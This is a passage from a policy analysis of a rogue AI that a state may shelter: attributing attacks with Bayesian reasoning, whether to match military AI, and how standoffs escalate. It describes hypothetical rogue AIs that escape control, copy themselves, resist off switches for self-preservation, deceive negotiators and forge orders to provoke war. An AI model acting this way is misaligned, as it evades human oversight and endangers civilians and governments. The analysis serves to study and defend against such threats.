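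*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution into three separate questions: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not settle the others. With a rogue AI, it may be that nobody commanded the deployment. A state could also help an AI that it had neither built nor deployed, so investigators would also need to ask who was keeping the AI running.

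### Questions that separate the cases

Suppose investigators trace an attack to data centres in state X. X may be using an AI that it controls, a rogue AI may be running there without X's help, or X may be helping a rogue AI. The table below lists what investigators might expect to find in each case. It is inferred from what each party would want and be able to do, since there are no recorded cases.

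| Question | X controls the AI | Rogue AI without help | Rogue AI with X's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the compute? | X, perhaps through a front company | Victims of theft or fraud, or the AI from its own earnings | X, its front companies or the AI |
| Does the attack damage X's own systems? | Rarely, except by accident or for show | Often, unless the AI wants to avoid attention at home | Sometimes, if the AI is careless or X's control is weak |
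| What does X do when warned? | Denies or delays, but can stop the attack | Investigates and tries to shut the AI down | Denies or delays, and may be unable to stop the attack |

Payment records can reveal that X is supplying the AI. They are less useful for detecting tolerance, because X can tolerate the AI without spending money. Records can also mislead if the AI has stolen the identity of a state-owned company.

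X's response to a warning is better evidence of its intentions, if the warning reaches someone with authority and contains enough detail to act on. A week of silence would not prove much, given how slowly the Medicare warning moved through the Australian government. If the same servers still had power and network service after several specific warnings, that would be much stronger evidence.

It is hard to tell whether a state controls an AI or is only helping it, because the state may lie in either case. One clue is whether the state can stop the attacks. If they end within an hour of its leaders agreeing to end them, it probably controls the AI. If they continue even though the state has promised to end them and has every reason to keep its promise, it may have less control than it thought. Neither result is conclusive, since a rogue AI might pause to protect its host, and a state that does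 control the AI might continue a deniable attack while pretending it can't stop it.

### A worked example

Investigators can combine such clues using Bayes' rule, a standard method for updating probabilities. They multiply the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose investigators begin with a 60% chance that X is attacking, a 25% chance that a rogue AI is acting alone and a 15% chance that X is helping a rogue AI. They then find that the attack traffic comes from X's data centres. They judge the chance of seeing this to be 0.5 if X is attacking, 0.2 if the AI is acting alone and 0.8 if X is helping it. Multiplying each starting chance by the corresponding figure gives 0.30, 0.05 and 0.12, which add up to 0.47. Dividing each product by 0.47 gives updated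 chances of about 64%, 11% and 26%.

Next, they learn that the attack has badly damaged X's own systems. They put the probability of such damage at 0.1 if X is the attacker, 0.3 if X is helping the AI, and 0.7 if the AI is acting alone.

| | X is attacking | Rogue AI alone | Rogue AI with X's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| After tracing traffic to X's data centres | 64% | 11% | 26% |
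| After finding damage to X's own systems | 30% | 35% | 36% |

The last two rows add up to 101% because of rounding. The explanation that looked least likely at the start is now slightly ahead, but the three are too close for a government to act as if it knew the answer. If the investigators had considered only a state attack and a lone rogue AI, as RAND's players mostly did, the same clues would have made a state attack 46% likely and a lone rogue AI 54% likely. The investigators might then have leaned towards treating X as a partner.

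The government can still base a decision on these figures. There is about a 65% chance that X is at fault, as the attacker or as a helper, and about a 70% chance that a rogue AI is loose. The government therefore has reason to secure its networks against a rogue AI and to be careful about what it tells X.

These results depend heavily on the investigators' assumptions. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, considers an attack's origin in a state's government computer systems "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming that state. If a lone rogue AI could easily hijack X's data centres, so that the chance of seeing the traffic in that case was 0.5 instead of 0.2, the final probability of a lone rogue AI would rise from 35% to 57%. If investigators instead raised the chance that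 X would stage damage to its own systems from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability that X was attacking would rise from 30% to 56%. The calculation also treats the clues as independent, although an AI concentrated in X's data centres might be more likely to damage systems nearby.

The investigators could now warn X and wait. Suppose the chance that X shuts the servers down within two weeks is 0.7 if it is an innocent host, but 0.1 if it is attacking or helping. If X shuts them down, the probability of a lone rogue AI rises to 79%. If it does not, that probability falls to 15%, with 39% for a state attack and 46% for a rogue AI with X's help. The warning would help show whether X was at fault, but not whether X could call the AI off, and the attacks might continue during the two weeks the government spent waiting.

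## Deciding whether to match the other side's military AI

While a government waited for state X to act on its warning, its generals would probably ask for more military AI, since X's army might soon have a rogue AI fighting beside it. Matching means building or deploying military AI to equal an adversary's. Specialists hold roughly four views on matching: match or exceed the rival, match it only in defence, become hard to knock out, or refuse to race. Most of them had the United States and China in mind, so applying their arguments to a rogue AI that a state is helping takes some inference.

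### Match or exceed

The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, wants to stay ahead of every rival. In an AI strategy signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI does what people intend.

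The strategy launched seven projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute.

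On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. He argued that Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Congress has to authorise the command, but according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no legislation (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

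The case for matching rests largely on how long armies take to learn. A government can buy drones quickly, but it can't buy crews who have fought with them. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, who thinks that once models are "good enough" the advantage goes to whoever deploys them quickly and connects them to operational data and command systems. Waiting could be especially dangerous in cyberwarfare. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease that shortage. A state with a few hundred skilled defenders could then face the equivalent of many thousands of skilled attackers.

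A state that held back would also be one of the few doing so. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022 and found that the Chinese army is prototyping AI to pilot unmanned vehicles, respond to cyberattacks and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest summit on responsible military AI signed its pledge, and China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused.

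Hegseth's judgement about alignment is hard to defend when the enemy is a rogue AI. The government is in danger because somebody's AI stopped obeying, and fielding similar systems faster, with fewer checks, makes it more likely that one of its own will do the same. Each new system is also another target. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which an AI agent playing China went after undefended AI software that the US side used for logistics, targeting its training data, access credentials and connections to suppliers so that American planners would work from corrupted information. A rogue AI with hacking skill would have good reason to try the same.

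An army may also find it hard to remove a model it has come to depend on. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over its refusal to license its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later American forces were relying on Anthropic's Claude for operations in Iran, according to press reports that Hiebert cites, and the Pentagon had six months to remove it from its systems. Six months is tolerable in a contract dispute but would have been far too long if Claude had turned out to share a dangerous flaw with a rogue AI.

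Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, makes a more careful version of the argument in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. He distinguishes the competition with China for economic and military supremacy from a race towards superintelligence, in which humanity competes against its own creations. He wants the United States to dominate the first without causing a disaster in the second. A state-backed rogue AI would make the two hard to separate, because an AI that came out of the superintelligence race would be fighting on behalf of a military rival.

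### Match in defence only

In 2023 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed a public letter calling for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI, as he recounts in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He also wanted a "plan B" in case prevention failed. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* suggests that non-profit laboratories in several countries work together on defences against rogue AIs, under international and democratic oversight. Spreading the work out would avoid a single point of failure and keep any one government or company from gaining too much power.

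Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives the fullest account of what such defences might look like in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that *AI 2027* lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut the spread 18-fold, enough to stop any existing airborne disease.

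Buterin does not expect defenders to win cleanly, but he thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He also expects software defence to beat attack eventually, because developers with good bug-finding AI can fix their code before releasing it. He sums up his preference as more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves".

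These measures have a diplomatic advantage over most military AI. An air filter cannot threaten a neighbour, so X would have no reason to arm against it, but X would have some reason to arm against bug-finding software or a drone interceptor that could carry a bomb.

Buterin's plan works only if the hostile AI does not run physical security everywhere, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not control public debate so thoroughly that people stop wanting to defend themselves. An AI allied with one state would control physical security only there, so other countries would start in a better position than the victims in *AI 2027*. The hacking condition is more doubtful for now. Buterin, who calls his own argument speculative, concedes that attackers with better bug-finding tools would have the advantage in the short term, and the Zero Energy results support this.

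Defence also leaves the rogue AI in place behind X's border. That may be acceptable if the AI stays about as capable as it was. But if it is using X's power stations to train better successors, the defenders have to keep improving at least as fast.

### Build resilience and keep options open

RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller think the United States should worry less about who first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Both superpowers eventually had missiles on submarines and in hardened silos, and enough of them would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. A country that could ride out such an attack had less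 reason to strike early.

In Frelinger and Mueller's AI counterpart, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military AI. They want to avoid disaster during the race and leave later leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than win the race or slow it down.

Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), makes the economic case. Jackson expects accidents to become normal in a world full of AI agents, because failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody foresees. A country's benefit from AI should therefore be measured after subtracting the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents. A more careful country starts three years later, gains 90 a year and loses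 10. The careful country's total overtakes the first country's 12 years after the first country started.

A country hurrying to match X's rogue AI might not have 12 years. Carl Shulman expects AI to quickly improve an ally's sensors and targeting. If he is right, the military balance could shift long before the harm from accidents was felt. A country riding out a nuclear attack could also expect the attack to end, whereas a rogue AI under state protection could keep growing while other countries reinforced their power grids. Much therefore depends on whether time favours the defenders. It may if X is poor and short of chips, but it probably does not if X can build data centres faster than its opponents can repair their networks.

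There is still a strong case for a government to spend on resilience first, because most of it is useful whichever explanation of the attack proves right. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between Washington and Beijing, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A government could build resilience alone, but it would need a partner for the restraint and assurances.

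### Refuse the race and seek limits

Two papers argue that racing is self-defeating even if most of what its supporters believe is true. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A rival would then see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have so much power over their own country that democracy might not survive.

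Players in Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in the same series as Robot Insurgency, followed the first part of this logic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that these payoffs understate the dangers of racing, such as preventive war and takeover by a misaligned AI. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures.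 The last two rows below subtract an invented amount for the danger to the side that races.

| What one side does | Its payoff if the other holds back | Its payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races, with the danger ignored | 4 | 2 |
| Races, with a danger of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Races, with a danger of 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With a danger of 1.5, each side does best by copying the other. Holding back is better if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and they think inspections could create the trust needed. With a danger of 2.5, holding back is better even if the other side is certain to race.

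Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that no opponent is certain to and that a state can influence what its opponent does. That argument is reasonable when the opponent is Beijing or Washington, but much less so when it is a rogue AI. If nobody can influence the AI, the choice depends on whether the danger in one's own systems is nearer to 1.5 or to 2.5, and nobody has measured that danger.

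Both papers are about a race to AGI or superintelligence, so they leave room for a mixed policy. Katzke and Futerman note that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. It could, for example, buy interceptor drones but refuse to train a more powerful AI to command them. Agreed limits on ordinary military AI would be harder to check, though, because Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work best on projects that are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and separate from the wider economy. Formal limits are also not close. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

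### Richardson's arms-race model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described arms races with a pair of equations in the first half of the twentieth century. Let *x* be the arms of country A and *y* the arms of country B:

rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The cost terms *a* and *b* measure how much a country's existing arms slow its further arming. The grievance terms *g* and *h* measure the hostility that would lead each country to arm even if the other had no arms.

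The race stops when both rates of change are zero. If cost is 1, grievance is 10 and reaction is 0.5 on both sides, each country settles at 20, because 0.5 × 20 + 10 − 20 = 0. If both reactions rise to 0.9, each settles at 100. Grievance directly accounts for 10 of that, and the other 90 is a response to the rival's arms. If both reactions reach 1, there is no ceiling. In general, a ceiling exists only if the product of the two costs exceeds the product of the two reactions.

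| Case (cost is 1 and grievance is 10 unless stated) | A's arms | B's arms |
|---|---|---|
| Both react at 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Both react at 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| A reacts at 0.5, B at 0.9 | 27 | 35 |
| Both react at 0.9, and B's cost falls to 0.8 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The case in which only A calms down is encouraging for people who favour restraint, because B's arms fall by about two-thirds even though B is as nervous as before. But A ends up with roughly four-fifths of B's strength, and a general might find that gap more alarming than the old stalemate at 100.

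The bottom row is closer to the case of a state-backed rogue AI. If the AI designs X's weapons and runs its factories, arming becomes cheaper for X. Even if nothing changes on the other side, a modest fall in X's cost removes the ceiling, because 1 × 0.8 is less than 0.9 × 0.9.

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They fit AI badly for other reasons too. They treat arms as a quantity that rises smoothly and that both sides can see, but a model can improve in secret, and thieves can copy it in an afternoon. They also assume that arms are a burden on the country that owns them, but private investors pay for much of AI. The Pentagon's strategy relies on "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private capital, so cost may slow an AI buildup less than it slowed battleship building. The equations have no term for war, or for a rival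 that attacks because it is falling behind. They also leave out the main danger in matching a rogue AI, which is that a country's own arms could turn on it.

### What past arms races led to

Researchers disagree about whether arms races cause war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that arose during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics replied that he had counted the world wars repeatedly, once for each pair of countries. In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated the count with a different measure of arming. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data were not preceded by such a build-up.

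Later work supports a weaker version of Wallace's claim. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2005 study of long-standing rivals, including pairs with no current dispute, in which Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely. Susan Sample found a link between military build-ups and war before 1945 but no clear link among major powers afterwards, when nuclear weapons had made war between them far more dangerous.

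Countries that expect a war arm for it, so these studies can't establish how much of the link is causal. They still give a government some reason to expect that matching X would raise the risk of war, especially if neither side has nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons might also do less to prevent war in an AI arms race than they did in the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman warn that superintelligence could threaten a country's ability to retaliate. If it did, the restraint seen in Sample's later cases would no longer be reliable.

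### How much a late start would cost

A government can wait to match the other side's military AI if it could catch up quickly. One rough guide to how long catching up would take is the gap between the leading models and the best open-weight ones, whose trained weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released.

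A gap this small means a middle-sized country without an AI industry could have capable military software within months of deciding it needed some. It also leaves a rogue AI with less to offer a potential sponsor.

A lag of a few months can still matter a great deal for a particular task, as the Zero Energy results showed. CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, therefore argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. It also found that agents built on models from China's DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. A government that matched X by downloading the nearest free model might get an agent that X's AI could turn against it.

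Katzke and Futerman distinguish between gradual improvement in AI and a sudden leap. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep rough parity by building their own, and none gains a decisive advantage. If there is a sudden leap, a state that starts matching afterward is too late. The case for matching early therefore depends on expecting a leap, but Katzke and Futerman think the theoretical risk of losing control is also highest in a leap.

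### When the rival is a rogue AI with a state behind it

A government trying to keep up with an AI that plans in seconds would have to let its own AI make more of the decisions. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, already see the Pentagon's adoption of commercial models as a change in who holds decision-making authority. Commanders can still require human approval, but an officer with four seconds to approve a strike would mostly be relying on the AI's judgment.

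The government's AI may have the same faults as the enemy's. A few companies build the leading models, using similar methods and overlapping data, and the rogue AI might be an escaped copy of a model the army uses. Suppose an army gives three AI systems a veto over each other, so that a disaster requires all three to fail, and each has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three systems are faulty is 0.1%. If the systems are all built on one base model and inherit the same fault, the chance is 10%, so the two extra systems add no protection, even if they come from different suppliers. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Bengio's insistence on avoiding a single point of failure is good military advice too.

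Mutual restraint is also harder to negotiate. In an ordinary arms race, a government can offer to stop if its rival stops. X could sincerely agree to that but be unable to make the AI comply. The AI might refuse to talk, or promise restraint while copying itself elsewhere. Game theorists have mostly studied a simpler contest. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the path to AGI as a series of moves between the United States and China. A rogue AI would be a third player with its own interests, able to change what either government stood to gain.

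Restraint toward X can still be useful, because X's own forces respond to what its neighbours do. A government could promise not to deploy new strike drones near X's border as long as X gave the AI no weapons factories. Inspectors could check a factory more easily than they could check a promise from the AI. If X had only tolerated the AI until then, a sudden build-up next door might persuade X to accept an alliance with it.

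A state that doesn't match the other side's military AI could still lose a war because of that choice. If the AI made the other side's missiles far more accurate and its hackers far more numerous, a neighbour with no defences could fall in weeks. The neighbour's own AI might betray it, but that risk is uncertain, whereas the missile attacks would already be under way. Matching is easiest to justify for narrow tasks where the threat is visible and people can check the result, such as shooting down drones or finding and fixing flaws in the country's own software. It is hardest to justify for an AI that would choose targets across a whole campaign or train its own successor.

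### What to settle before matching

A government could put these questions to its defence ministry before it approved a matching programme:

- Which specific attack would succeed without this system and fail with it? If nobody can name one, the rival's spending is the only reason for the programme.
- Does the system share a base model, training data or a supplier with the rogue AI, or with the other systems meant to keep it in check?
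- How long would it take to switch the system off, and could the army still fight afterwards? The Pentagon's six months for removing Claude is a useful warning.
- What could the system do to X that X would reasonably fear, and could a version without that ability do the job?
- Would the same money do more good if it went on backup power, spare communications and better-defended networks?
- What would X have to do for the programme to stop, and has anybody told X?

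The last two are easy to skip in a crisis, when ministers want something they can announce.

Once a programme is under way, trouble would probably show first in testing. Officials might waive trials to meet a deadline, as the Pentagon's monthly board can do for any trial that the law does not require. They might also report only favourable results. Hegseth's strategy calls for measures of speed, use and effect on missions, but its public text does not call for a count of accidents or of the times a system exceeded its permissions. Officials would have reason to pause if such counts were rising or were not being kept.

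Another sign would be officers approving nearly all of the AI's recommendations within seconds, or repeatedly postponing the drill in which they fight with it switched off. Either would mean that control has passed to the AI in practice, whatever the rules are. Abroad, the worst sign would be X responding to each new deployment by giving its rogue AI more compute or more weapons. A defence ministry would be tempted to take this as proof that it was right to match, and to ask for more.

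## How a standoff escalates and how to slow it

Each round of a build-up leaves a government and state X better armed and more afraid of each other, but that alone does not start a war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that, because war destroys things governments could have divided between them, rational governments fight mainly when they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. This is now called the bargaining theory of war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the theory to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He does not consider a government fighting on the AI's side, so extending his argument to X takes some inference.

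### Why a deal can fail

Suppose the government and X dispute something worth 1, and a war would destroy 20% of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each side more than 0.4, so they have plenty of room for a deal.

That room for a deal disappears if both sides are too confident. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no split of a prize worth 1 can give both that much. With these costs of war, a deal becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%.

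Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common when AI is involved. A model's test score can't be converted into a chance of winning a war, and there are no similar past wars to learn from. Both sides also have reasons to bluff. X might exaggerate what its AI can do to scare off an attack, or play it down to avoid provoking one. X's own generals might not know what the AI can do if they rely on its account of itself. On the other side, Goldstein thinks people may be overconfident because they see AI as a docile tool and never consider bargaining with it.

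A coming shift in power can prevent a deal even if both sides agree about everything else. Suppose the government has a 60% chance of winning today, but X's AI is improving so fast that both sides expect this to fall to 30% in two years. War today is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the government. In two years X could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting and would accept no less, which would leave the government at most 0.44. X can promise now to be generous later, but nobody can force it to keep that promise. Unless X can offer enough compensation in advance, the government does better by attacking now.

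If the government's chance were going to fall only to 50%, X would later accept as little as 0.4, and peace could hold. The largest shift or disagreement that peace can survive depends on how destructive both sides expect a war to be. In this simple model, the limit happens to be the same for shifts and disagreements.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Shared overconfidence, or fall in one side's chance of winning, that rules out a deal |
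|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | more than 25 percentage points |
| 40% | more than 67 percentage points |

Military AI could push governments towards the top row by making war look less deadly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three researchers associated with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that states might fight more readily if most of the casualties were machines. A war that began with drones and hacking might become deadlier, but governments decide based on what they expect.

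Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power. Sudden shifts are more dangerous because the weakening side has no time to find allies, build up its own forces or negotiate. AI could cause sudden shifts, since new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow, and an AI that improves itself might advance even faster. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent this kind of shift. A government that saw X connecting a huge new data centre to the grid might attack for the same reason, so X could lower the risk of war by expanding slowly and in ways that are easy to observe.

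Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, though he thought they seldom explained wars. A demand to shut down a rogue AI seems to create such a dispute, because the AI is either running or it isn't. X could still bargain over how much compute the AI gets, which weapons it can reach and who may inspect its buildings. But a government that thought any surviving copy was an intolerable danger would reject all of these partial concessions.

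### Promises nobody can enforce

Some concessions are hard to make because they weaken whoever makes them. Goldstein's examples are an off switch and a limit on self-improvement. An AI that accepted an off switch would have much less bargaining power afterwards, so it would need to trust people not to use the switch.

X's rulers would have a similar worry about giving up the AI, because other governments might be negotiating with X only because the AI made it dangerous. Libya agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. A ruler who remembered that might ask for a guarantee that would outlast the next American election, but no president can give one.

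Once fighting starts, the two sides have to agree on limits, often without speaking to each other. In Goldstein's example, the outcome is worth 0.4 to each side if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, the outcome is worth nothing to that side and 0.3 to the other. A side therefore expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

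The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often settle on limits, which he called focal points, that are obvious to both, such as a river, a border or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein argues that many of these would be missing from a war between people and AI. An AI has no civilians or cities that people could spare in exchange for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

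X's involvement would restore some of these limits. X has a border, an army and a population, so each government could spare the other's cities and expect the same in return. But X can't guarantee that the AI will respect the agreement. If the AI attacked a hospital network abroad, the country attacked would have to decide whether X had broken the agreement. If the AI kept copies of itself in a third country, the war might spread there even if both governments wanted to confine it to X's territory.

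### Fear of being struck first

In November 1979, American warning computers showed what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and told them the warning was a false alarm.

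Petrov had enough time to think, but a commander facing AI-run cyberattacks or drone swarms might not. Goldstein notes that AI systems may force people to decide much faster and that mistakes become more common with speed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that covert AI activity could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between. According to the same paper, nobody knows where states would draw their red lines, or how an adversary would respond to an attack on its AI infrastructure.

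Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It can break down when a government fears attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the government loses 40 points if it strikes first, because of the fighting that follows and the blame for starting it. It loses 100 if it waits and is struck, and nothing if both sides wait. Its expected loss from waiting is then 100 times the probability it assigns to an attack by X. Once that probability exceeds 40%, striking first has the lower expected loss.

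Shorter warning time can push *q* past that point even if nobody's intentions change. Suppose the government thinks there is a 20% chance that X is planning to attack. It must also allow for the chance that X will attack by mistake after a false alarm, which is greater if X has less time to check. If the chance of a mistaken attack is 5%, the total chance of an attack is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%.

| Time X has to check an alarm | Chance that X attacks by mistake | Total feared chance of attack | Cheaper choice for the government |
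|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 5% | 24% | Wait |
| Ten minutes | 15% | 32% | Wait |
| Two minutes | 30% | 44% | Strike |

X's commanders can reason the same way. Once they realise that the government has a reason to strike, they have a stronger reason to strike first, and each side's fear increases the other's. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can lead to a war that neither government planned, even if both would much rather wait.

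In the same example, if backup systems and well-protected forces cut the loss from being struck from 100 to 60, the threshold rises from 40% to 67%, and waiting is the better choice in every row. This is the logic behind the RAND proposal to be able to ride out an attack. AI could also lower the threshold. If it made a first strike so effective that the loss from striking was only 20, the threshold would be 20%, and the government would strike even when X had an hour to check.

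### A rogue AI that provokes a war on purpose

Cold War strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other. A rogue AI could have a strong motive to try this, because governments at war with each other are less likely to cooperate against it. In Joshua Clymer's fictional scenario, the escaped AI sets the United States and China against each other for much the same reason.

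In the first-strike example, the AI would only need to raise the government's estimate of the chance of an attack from 24% to a little over 40%. It could do this by attacking one side and making the other look responsible, by interfering with sensors, or by forging orders. The Los Alamos researchers expect AI to be useful for disinformation that hides who carried out an attack. Officials who already distrusted X would probably believe a forgery more readily than they should.

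An AI that X was helping would have to be more careful. A war could destroy the power stations and data centres it depended on, so early in the relationship it might want X to stay out of trouble. It would have less reason to avoid war once it had secure copies elsewhere. If it learned that X's rulers were secretly negotiating to hand it over, it might want a war as the quickest way to end the talks. Both governments should therefore suspect the AI, as well as each other, if there is a sudden provocation during a promising negotiation.

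### Who can be deterred

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that deterrence might not make sense against a powerful rogue AI. The Los Alamos researchers doubt that an uncontrolled AI would share the incentives that make people back down when threatened. They think sanctions, legal penalties and even force could lose their effect once the AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and energy.

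But they also describe this AI as "self-preserving", and an AI that wants to survive has something to lose. Goldstein starts from the same point, arguing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, freedom and resources, so an AI with goals has reason to protect what it has. If it can also predict how others will react, it can compare the gains from an attack with the losses. On this view, an AI that needed ten data centres for its plans would care about a threat to destroy five of them, whether or not it felt fear.

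The disagreement is partly about how strong the AI is. Goldstein limits his argument to AI of roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. An AI that needed a few large buildings in X would have much more to fear from losing one of them than an AI with copies in hundreds of hidden places would from losing one copy.

A threat must also leave the AI better off if it complies. Suppose the AI expects a 90% chance of shutdown if it behaves and 95% if it attacks. The threat then adds only five percentage points of risk, so even a small benefit could make an attack worthwhile. If good behaviour cut the chance of shutdown to 20%, the same threat would add 75 points. Governments would struggle to offer the AI that lower risk, because most of them would want it gone whatever it did, and the AI would know this.

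The aiding government is easier to deter because it can survive the end of the crisis. Other states can credibly offer to leave X's rulers in power and restore trade if X cuts off the AI, and they have long experience making such offers.

Deterring X would not necessarily restrain the AI. If other governments threatened to bomb X's ports whenever the AI attacked anyone, they would be punishing X for acts it might be unable to prevent, and the AI could provoke the bombing whenever it would benefit from a war. It makes more sense to threaten X over things its officials control, such as delivering chips, supplying electricity or giving the AI access to missiles.

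### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

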